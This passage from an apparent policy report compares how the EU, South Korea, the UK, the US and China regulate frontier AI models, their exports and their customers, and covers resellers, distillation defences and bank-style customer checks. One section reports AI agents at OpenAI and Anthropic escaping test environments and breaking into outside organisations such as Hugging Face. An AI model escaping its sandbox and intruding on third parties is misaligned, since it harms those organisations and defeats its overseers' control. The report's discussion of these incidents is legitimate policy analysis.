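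Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

The second of those dates usually matters more. A cluster with the capacity named in Biden's 2023 order, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, would pass the threshold after

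10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds,

or about three days. The developer will have planned the run long before that, so the two weeks can begin before training does.

A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and not dangerous enough for the duties to apply. If the Commission rejects the argument, they apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, and the provider must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

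That power lets the Commission reach models that fall below the compute threshold. A version of DeepSeek-V3 three times as large in every part, trained on the same data, would take about 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. China's draft would restrict that model because of its size, but the Commission would have to identify it before using its power.

Critics mostly complain that the threshold is too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary (ai-act-law.eu). A low threshold does little harm if the only result is a notification, but it is harder to defend when each notified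 model also needs scrutiny and the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before offering a model there. The representative checks that the provider has done its paperwork, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Article 54, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. Developers of open-weight models are exempt if they publish enough information under a free licence, unless the model presents systemic risk. A Chinese developer can therefore need a representative in the EU even for a large model that it releases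 for free.

### Reporting serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, and the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have up to 15 days to report other serious incidents.

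The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the contents of a serious incident report: the timeline, the harm, who was affected, the chain of events, the model's role, and the cause. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A report could mention a foreign hacker, but only one who had already done serious damage. As in California, the provider would not have to report an account that it banned before it caused such damage.

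The Code also gives vetting API users as one example of how a provider might reduce a model's risks, but a provider can choose other safeguards. Following the Code does not guarantee compliance, because only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a provider has met its duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such standards for these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updates.

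### What the Commission can do to a foreign company

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Under *Article 101*, it can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to 5 per cent of it. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

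The first test concerns two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The companies voluntarily disclosed some documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

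OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. So the Commission can already get information from developers in California, whatever comes of any investigations.

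Its power to punish them is less certain. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The exclusion does not apply to tests "in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape.

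According to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the model is essential to a service that the company sells. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has a better argument where the model was already on sale in Europe, since the provider then had to assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. A model that OpenAI had never released or relied on for a product would be a much harder case.

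The requests also concerned customers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said they covered security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". A provider might have to explain how it detects hackers among its users, but that is much less than having to hand over a list of its users.

Since July 2026, however, a company that builds products on a model has been able to complain to the European Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the Act, using the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A customer in Europe may therefore report Anthropic, which has promised in the United States to report its malicious customers to the government.

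### When a European developer exports

Regulation 2021/821, the dual-use regulation, governs exports from the EU. Its EU-wide list covers goods, software and technology that need a licence to leave the Union, and national authorities decide on the applications. The revision of the list that took effect in November 2025 added quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but not model weights. A French developer can therefore ordinarily send its weights to Jakarta without a licence. A member state can control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights, so France could restrict exports of weights on its own.

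The regulation also requires exporters to notify their national authority if they know that an unlisted item is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. The authority then decides whether to require a licence.

Article 5 applies the same procedure to cyber-surveillance. An exporter that is aware, from its own checks, that an unlisted surveillance item is intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law must notify the authority. The authority can also act first by telling an exporter that it needs a licence.

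This is a duty about foreign customers, because an exporter cannot judge an item's intended use without knowing something about the buyer. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter's own checks find, so a company that makes few checks will have little to report. BIS's definition of knowledge is stricter, since it includes awareness of a high probability. The Commission's 2024 guidelines recommend examining both the product and the buyer, but companies do not have to follow them.

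A general language model would probably fall outside Article 5. The regulation covers items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. A language model analyses such data well, but it was not specially designed to do so.

Suppose a company in Lyon adapts a model to search intercepted text messages for signs of dissent and sells the weights to a foreign interior ministry. The adapted model plausibly meets the definition, and if the company knows the ministry imprisons people for what they write, it has to notify the French authorities. If the ministry instead opens an ordinary API account and submits the messages itself, it gets much the same help from a product that the definition doesn't cover.

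It is also unclear whether API access counts as an export. The European definition covers making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the Union, as well as transmitting it. That wording gives an authority more scope to treat API access as an export than BIS had in 2014. If the Lyon company kept its surveillance model in France and let the ministry log in, an official could reasonably say that it had made the software available abroad. The company would answer that the ministry received only results. The regulation does not settle the question, and the 27 national authorities may answer it differently. The official's reading seems stronger for a tool built for one foreign police force than for a chatbot open to everyone.

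### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European law, it covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, so a foreign developer cannot avoid it by keeping its servers elsewhere.

South Korea's safety duties start at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European figure. The decree that sets this threshold adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious and widespread its risks are. A company whose model meets these criteria must identify and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, have a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must also tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label what it produces, but none of these duties requires them to identify their users.

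A foreign company without an address or place of business in South Korea has to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three tests:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, roughly $700 million;
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, roughly $7 million;
- it had an average of at least a million users a day in South Korea over three months.

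The representative deals with the ministry on the company's behalf, for example by submitting the safety results. An AI company with an office in Seoul does not need one, so the duty mainly affects firms that serve Koreans entirely from abroad.

The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027. Even then, a fine of 30 million won is trivial for a frontier developer, so compliance depends much more on companies wanting good relations with the ministry than on the penalty. The law's defenders can argue that a light start suits a country trying to build its own AI industry, and that officials can learn from the first reports before they punish anyone.

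### The United Kingdom

The UK's Labour government came to office in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It repeatedly postponed a bill, and none appears to have become law by December 2026. The AI Security Institute has no general legal power to demand access to models, so it relies on agreements with developers. Such access allowed it to help test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

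British export controls require a licence to send listed software or technology abroad, including by electronic means. In April 2024 the government added national entries for quantum computers, some chip technology and other items, but not for model weights. As in the EU, an unlisted item can need a licence because of its use. In 2022 the government widened its controls on military use and extended them to China. It can now tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country may use it. This power works much like an "is informed" letter and could stop a British developer from sending weights to a Chinese military laboratory.

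The EU's Article 5 does not apply in Great Britain, because the regulation came after Brexit, but it does apply in Northern Ireland. British officials consider human rights when they decide on licence applications, but an exporter of an unlisted surveillance tool may never have to apply for a licence.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does certain kinds of AI work. Ministers can also review purchases and licences of technology. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, and they could probably block an exclusive licence of a model's weights. The Act covers British buyers too, but ministers consider who the buyer is when they judge the risk, so the Act may be the strongest British check on foreign recipients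 of AI.

### Regulating as a buyer

Most of the frontier models that Europeans and South Koreans use come from American or Chinese companies. The European Union and South Korea cannot decide who else gets those models, but they can set conditions for selling them locally. The local customers are mostly their own citizens and companies. A rule that made Anthropic identify every user in Germany would give an American company a lot of personal data about Germans and do little to show whether the model was safe.

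The objection is that such duties only help when the supplier wants to keep serving its customers. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 to comply with an American order, the AI Act gave European customers no protection. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, but it cannot make a foreign company keep one running. The new complaints channel wouldn't have helped either, because closing a service does not breach the duties the channel covers.

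The EU could also require developers to continue service, but a developer that faced criminal penalties at home for doing so would probably break the rule. In 2018 the EU updated a similar law, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran, and most of the large ones left Iran anyway. It would be more realistic to require notice before a developer withdraws service for commercial reasons, though this would not help when a government order takes effect without warning.

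Europe has some power as a supplier, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI companies depend on. Withholding the machines would also hurt European industry, so the threat is more useful for deterring a long ban than for ending a short one. Downloaded weights offer more practical protection, because no government can switch them off from abroad. A hospital could keep a weaker open-weight model ready on its own servers and test it regularly.

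To plan for an interruption, governments would need to know which hospitals, banks and power companies rely on which model. The AI Act's notifications don't include that information, but a European register of important users would. Officials could build the register by asking those organisations directly, so no foreign developer would have to hand over its customer list.

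## How would the same sale be treated in the United States, China and the European Union?

A developer in Paris has to notify the European Commission about a powerful model, while one in Hangzhou has to register the buyer of such a model with MOFCOM. Comparing how each jurisdiction's law treats the same four deals makes such differences easier to see.

Suppose it is early December 2026, and developers in San Francisco, Hangzhou and Paris each have a closed language model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. That is above the training compute thresholds in California's SB 53, China's draft and the EU's AI Act. All three already sell their models at home, and the Hangzhou developer used no core or important data.

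### API access for a Chinese-owned company in Singapore

A company in Singapore wants API access to help answer its customers' emails. A group in Shenzhen owns all its shares.

The San Francisco developer checks the company and its owners against the Treasury's sanctions lists, and must not knowingly support military intelligence or weapons work. If it finds no problem, it does not have to file anything before or after the sale. The Chinese parent matters only if it is under sanctions. For 18 days in June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to sell this customer access to Fable 5, as it would have for a Norwegian customer.

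The developer may still decline the sale because of the customer's parent company. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its models, including China. It would therefore turn this customer away, though a developer with a looser policy could lawfully make the sale.

The Hangzhou developer doesn't register anything with MOFCOM and wouldn't need a licence under the draft. The Paris developer screens the customer against European sanctions lists. It has already notified the Commission about its model but doesn't have to report anything about the customer.

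If the Singapore company rented 800 H200 chips in Malaysia instead, the data centre would need a BIS licence because the company's parent is in Shenzhen.

### Weights on a Gulf customer's servers

Next, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi wants to install each model on its own servers for two years and sell access to its clients.

As with the sale to Jakarta, the San Francisco developer would not ordinarily need an export licence for the weights, though BIS could require one by letter. The developer must check that the buyer is not on a restricted list and ask about military uses, but it does not have to file routine reports.

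The US government promotes some deals of this kind. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The article describes a policy of tightly reviewing advanced chips while helping companies sell American systems abroad.

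The chips in the Abu Dhabi servers do need a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the United Arab Emirates. The chip exporter has to apply to BIS before shipping, whichever model the customer plans to run, so the Hangzhou and Paris developers also depend on an American licence if their customer uses American chips. BIS warned in 2025 about using such chips to run Chinese models, which may make the customer hesitate to choose the Hangzhou model.

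The Hangzhou developer must register the deal with MOFCOM before it sends the weights, and under the draft it would need an ordinary licence.

The Paris developer can normally send the weights without telling anyone, unless it knows of a planned use, such as in weapons of mass destruction, that triggers the EU's notification duties. Of the three governments, only China's routinely learns who is getting the weights.

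### Open release of new weights

Each developer now trains a successor with the same amount of computing and publishes the weights.

In the United States, published weights generally fall outside the export regulations, so the developer needs no licence and has nobody to screen. Under SB 53, it must publish a report on its website by the time it releases the model, listing the intended uses and summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. The federal review before release is voluntary.

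The Hangzhou developer apparently has to register the release with MOFCOM first. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed MOFCOM's technology export registration for the open release and overseas licensing of some models it had recently released or expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). So a company can evidently register a model before publishing it. The earlier account came from state-linked media, and MiniMax's notice adds a statement from a company itself.

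Under China's draft, this developer would get an automatic licence. A smaller model might not need one. The draft also restricts models in the world's top ten, and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) reports that the annex uses a model's rank on public evaluations at the time of export. A model that nobody outside the company has used will usually have no public rank on the day its weights are released.

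The Paris developer must notify the Commission about the successor, probably before training starts. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model this large from the systemic-risk duties. None of the three governments gets a list of the people who download the weights.

### Selling the developer

Finally, a Japanese group offers to buy each company outright. The duties now concern the buyer.

In the United States, the deal would probably go to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury that reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks. Most filings are voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the company has certain technology that would need an export licence to reach the buyer, or if a foreign government holds a large enough stake in the buyer. Closed weights probably met the technology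 test while they were under export control, so BIS may have removed the main reason for a compulsory filing when it deleted that control.

The parties would be wise to file anyway, because CFIUS can examine a deal after it closes. In 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the American assets behind TikTok, partly because of a purchase that ByteDance had completed in 2017.

The Hangzhou developer must register the change of control with MOFCOM beforehand. A foreign buyer that would gain control of important information technology must declare the deal to the state planning agency, which can prohibit it. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026) reports that the agency cited rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data exports when it stopped Meta's purchase of Manus. The agency found that Manus had not fully separated from its affiliates in China. This account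 comes from an online digest, and the agency's full decision is not public, so the legal reasoning is less certain.

Founders who want to move abroad before selling now also face the State Council's provisions on outbound investment. These add compliance requirements for exports of technology, services and data, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*.

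MOFCOM's registration of takeovers may be temporary, because the final catalogue will replace it and a sale of shares alone does not require any technology to leave China. The planning agency could still review the deal.

In the EU, national governments decide whether to allow the sale. France requires foreign buyers to get approval from its economy ministry before taking control of companies that do certain sensitive AI research, so the Japanese group would probably have to apply. The EU strengthened its common screening framework in mid-2026, according to Shenzhen's trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The reform requires all member states to screen foreign investment in sensitive fields, including AI, but gives them time to comply.

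The three systems are most alike here. Officials in all of them can examine the buyer before the deal closes and stop the sale.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Object controlled | Trigger | Customer data the state receives | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Two Anthropic models, including API access | Export to, or access by, any foreign national | Details in a licence application | None | Withdrawn |
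| US control on weights | Closed model weights | Sending the weights abroad | Details in a licence application | 10^26 operations | Never enforced; deleted in November 2026 |
| US data-centre rule | Advanced chips | Use in a foreign data centre that serves companies with a parent in China or certain other countries | Details in a licence application | 12 million TPP | In force |
| US developers' cooperation | New models and misuse | A company's promise or an official request | Varies; OpenAI sent names of proposed customers | None published | Voluntary |
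| Chinese registration | Listed AI technology | Sale or licence abroad, or foreign control | Recipient, destination, use and value | The draft's tests | In force |
| Chinese draft catalogue | The same technology | Technology leaves China | Buyer and contract, for an ordinary licence | For large models: 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or global top ten; separate data tests | Draft |
| EU AI Act | Models on the EU market | Offering a model in the EU | None routinely | 10^25 operations for notification | In force |
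| EU cyber-surveillance rule | Unlisted surveillance items | Exporter knows of intended repression or serious abuses | Buyer and intended use | None | In force |
| Investment reviews in all three | Ownership of the developer | Foreign takeover | The buyer and its owners | Varies | In force |

The American and Chinese rules on models are almost opposites. In June the US Commerce Department restricted access to models over a network, while China's draft rules exempt such access. China requires registration when a developer licenses its model technology abroad, while the United States has dropped its general licensing rule for such transfers.

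The United States controls finished chips. According to the ministry's answers in 凤凰网, China's draft covers chip designs but not products made with the listed technologies.

*Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026) suggested in July that the United States and China increasingly saw their best models as strategic assets to control rather than export freely. That was a fair reading then, but China has since proposed leaving API access as it is, and the United States has moved most of its effort back to controlling chips.

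To explain why the two countries differ, analysts have looked at what each country's companies sell, where each country has an advantage, and which laws its officials can use. Both governments cite fear of hacking, so that fear doesn't explain the difference. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, AsiaOne reports.

### What the companies sell

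Leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models, while many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A government that wants its companies to succeed abroad has a reason to protect the way they reach customers.

China's promise of automatic licences for open releases fits its interests, because making open release difficult would put other countries' reliance on Chinese models at risk. The trade magazine Compliance Week calls open weights China's most successful strategy for global distribution, especially in poorer countries. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond DeepSeek* that wide adoption of these models may change whose technology other countries rely on. MOFCOM has pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models.

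But Chinese officials considered limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting customers abroad use the models. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) consulted companies about this in the summer. By October the ministry had chosen to treat downloads much more leniently. Companies may have persuaded it, in which case their business model explains the result, but only because they lobbied for it.

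In the United States, commercial interest should have protected API access in June. It did not stop Lutnick's order, but it may help explain why the order lasted only 18 days.

The explanation also implies that Beijing will have less reason to protect open release if Chinese developers keep more of their best models closed. Compliance Week expects the most capable Chinese models to reach the public first through monitored APIs, perhaps with real-name registration, and thinks open release would be the hardest decision. Real-name registration would be a true KYC check, which the October draft does not require.

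### Who has the chips

The US government can use chips as a control because Chinese developers want American chips and cannot easily replace them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much policy could change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China makes few chips | Gap in 2030 if China makes many |
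|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce controls on smuggling and remote access, and stop licensing H200s to China | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The figures for 2030 are scenarios and should be treated with caution, but they show why Washington puts so much effort into chips. They also show that controls can only do so much, because strict controls with strong Chinese production would leave the same gap in 2030 as loose controls with weak Chinese production.

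The dispute over policy is partly about whether AI will soon build its own successors without human help. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States has a short time to use its lead, so any computing power sold to China now could be very harmful. Jensen Huang expects more gradual progress and would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If Huang is right about the pace, strict controls mostly give China a reason to make its own chips.

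China has no comparable power over other countries in AI. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, argues that China's power in export controls comes from critical resources rather than frontier technology. According to figures the school cites, China refines about 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths and makes 94 per cent of permanent magnets. A carmaker that can't get magnets may have to stop production, but a company that can't get a Chinese model can usually buy an American one. If China licensed models strictly, its developers would therefore lose sales and Beijing would gain little power over their customers.

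Of the factors discussed here, America's lead in chips best explains its focus on hardware. It doesn't explain why BIS gave up its control on model weights, since American companies also lead in models. Part of the reason may be that those companies rarely sell their weights.

The advantage does not explain the timing either. Rhodium Group reports that Commerce delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Bessent and others, before adding it and six other South-East Asian companies on 23 November. If Commerce had also won the argument over the November rule, the rule would have been weaker even though the United States had the same chips.

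### Which laws officials can use

China's registration duty extends an older system of contract registration, which Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) therefore only had to require the paperwork earlier and in more cases. The United States has no general register of technology contracts, so it would need a new rule to collect the same information.

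The American system makes it easier to act against one company. Commerce can impose a licence requirement by letter, and Cremean (2025) argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. This helps explain how Lutnick could stop access to two models in an afternoon. MOFCOM can also order registration "by notice", but it has apparently not used that power against API access. So the available laws explain the form of the duties better than they explain what each government chose to control.

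The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) published a comparison of American and Chinese controls in April, before either country's autumn rules came out. *AI 企业出海（三）* describes how American controls were spreading from chips to model training, cloud computing and evasion. It found that China used two systems that only partly overlap, one for technology trade and one for dual-use items. The firm expected regulators to look at computing power, models, technology and delivery together. The November chip rule fits that forecast well, but China's draft fits it less well because it leaves out the most common form of delivery.

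MOFCOM's spokesperson said that other major economies control AI exports and that China had drawn on international practice. The comparison is sound for chips, but the closest American precedent for controlling model weights was a licence requirement that BIS had already said it would not enforce.

### How openly they make rules

In July, China was still making its AI export rules largely in private. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found only reports of closed-door meetings and an unofficial proposal from legal scholars. Three months later, China published a draft with numerical thresholds. The public had a month to comment before the licence requirements took effect, but the registration duty applied at once.

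The United States has been no more consistent. Lutnick sent his June letter privately and gave no reasons, while BIS published the November chip rule in full but put it into effect before the public could comment.

Americans had more ways to object. A customer sued over the June order, and members of Congress demanded the evidence for it. The Chinese ministries say they listened to research institutes, industry groups and major companies before publishing the draft, but no public record shows who asked for what, so it is hard to tell whether the API exemption came from companies' lobbying, from MOFCOM's own view of what counts as an export, or from a wider decision to keep foreign customers. Montufar-Helu's view is that Beijing wants to keep research at home and sell access abroad. The text of the draft is consistent with that, but also with the lobbying and MOFCOM explanations.

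## Do customer checks and reports reach the users they are meant for?

No government makes American developers check all their foreign customers, but the largest developers already check many of them. These checks can show who opened an account but give little information about who is using it. Anthropic closed more than 11 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of reasons, yet people in Beijing can still buy access to Claude from a reseller, often for about a tenth of the official price.

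### What developers already do

Anthropic's terms barred customers in China, but Chinese companies kept buying access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began to consider ownership as well as location. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, the bar covers companies majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by owners in places such as China, and a smaller stake can count if it gives control.

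Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary in Singapore cannot easily resist. It also mentioned distillation. The ban on China-controlled firms is crude because it treats a company that answers customers' emails the same as one that designs weapons. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

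OpenAI checks customers who want particular products or models. It began verifying organisations in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks. A business gives its legal name, address and intended use, and sometimes a registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person shows an original government identity document, may have to take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had, so the check restricts only selected features.

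Anthropic can also require identity documents from users whose accounts appear to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't provide them. This burdens far fewer people than a check at sign-up would.

The strictest arrangement is vetted access, in which a developer offers a risky capability only to customers it has approved. Project Glasswing worked this way for Mythos 5, and in February 2026 OpenAI started a similar programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber. There is some evidence that vetting helps. Anthropic found distillation campaigns against its generally available models but saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. A short customer list makes it hard to use thousands of false accounts, but it also excludes many honest defenders who have not yet been approved.

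Anthropic publishes totals for its bans. Anthropic gave the figures for late 2025 in January, and Anthropic updated them in July.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3 per cent | 11 per cent |

The totals combine every kind of violation, so they don't show how many bans concerned foreign customers or national security. Bans rose eightfold while successful appeals rose about 25-fold, which suggests that mistakes became more common as Anthropic banned more accounts, unless it became more generous on appeal. The 42,000 reversals probably undercount the mistaken bans, since many people who lose an account unfairly will go to another company instead of appealing.

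### Buying Claude in Beijing

The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where six of the roughly 30 tenants sell Chinese customers access to Claude and other American models, according to one occupant. In November, *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) described resellers who advertise openly on GitHub and the shopping site Taobao and take payment in yuan.

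Nobody has measured the market well. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a South Korean newspaper's report of tens of thousands of such businesses across China. All three accounts mention the building in Haidian, but they rely on the same witness, so they don't confirm each other. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) gives the largest dollar figure, saying that grey-market buyers brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion, which is best read as a ceiling.

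Resale prices are better documented. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found Claude on sale for about 10 per cent of the official price, according to Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026). Lenhard tracked 49 resellers for a security company, and the ten cheapest charged 94 to 98 per cent below the list price (*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, 2026).

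A reseller that paid the full price could not survive by charging a tenth of it. Part of the discount comes from fraud and from discounts that developers meant for other people, such as academics. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI laboratories as training data. Anthropic believes that the Chinese developer MiniMax set up its own resale service to collect such conversations, using a company with no visible link to MiniMax.

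Some customers don't get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models sold by three unofficial services, using a technique that identifies a model from its answers. Eleven failed the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly when bought from Google, but only about 37 per cent when bought from the resellers. The study did not include Claude, but if Claude's resellers behave the same way, sales figures overstate how much access Chinese customers have to American models.

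The trade is hard to close down because many small businesses split the work. Some supply accounts, others pass requests to the American provider, and others find customers. Qian found that when a developer closes one account, the rest of the chain keeps operating and a replacement service appears within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. When Anthropic banned the first large group of accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group.

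Most of the end users are probably harmless. IANS reports that scholars and engineers buy access to Claude because they prefer it to Chinese models for programming. Zhang and colleagues found unofficial services in the code behind 187 research papers, most of them written in places such as China where developers restrict access.

But a reseller's harmless customers also hide the others. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's passport would have identified the reseller but not this customer.

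### What reduced distillation

Anthropic had more success when it changed what its models reveal. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that distillers collected around 90 to 99 per cent less data.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that distillers mostly want the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. Anthropic now restricts access to that reasoning, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive by lowering the account's usage limits and charging for blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. The measures other than the bans don't depend on knowing who the customer is.

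The 90 per cent fall in collected data doesn't measure how much less useful distillation has become. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a standard programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Without the same model's score before distillation, it is hard to tell how much the summaries helped.

These measures also affect honest customers. Some software developers have had to rewrite programs that use Claude, and customers still pay for harmless requests that are blocked. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand. The company also gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens of traffic. It pointed out that distillers are paying customers, so the easiest course for an AI developer is to do nothing. That is a good argument for imposing the same legal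 duty on all AI developers, because careful ones currently lose sales to careless ones.

Even if the law required identity checks, any lawful customer could still turn a model's answers into training data after the sale, as Fedasiuk describes. No check at the start can rule that out.

### What banks have learned

For decades, banks have had to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, so their record is the best available guide to what a similar duty on AI developers might do. Their record on detection is not very encouraging, since the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The checks may also deter some criminals from using banks, which that figure doesn't measure.

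The quality of the checks varies widely. In a study published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies. Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, although international standards call for it. An AI provider that accepts company documents relies partly on how carefully firms like these check their customers.

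American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury office that collects them. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions whose systems had produced about 16 million alerts in a year. Staff turned about 640,000 of those alerts into reports. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up about 4 per cent of the reports.

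The institute wants lighter rules, and follow-up is a narrow measure of a report's usefulness. Investigators also search old reports when they open a new case, so a report that seems useless when it arrives can help years later. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that more than 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations.

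The same office studied 11 banks and found that compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Compliance would probably also take a larger share of expenses at small AI providers than at large ones, because screening software and a trained compliance officer cost much the same however many customers a company has.

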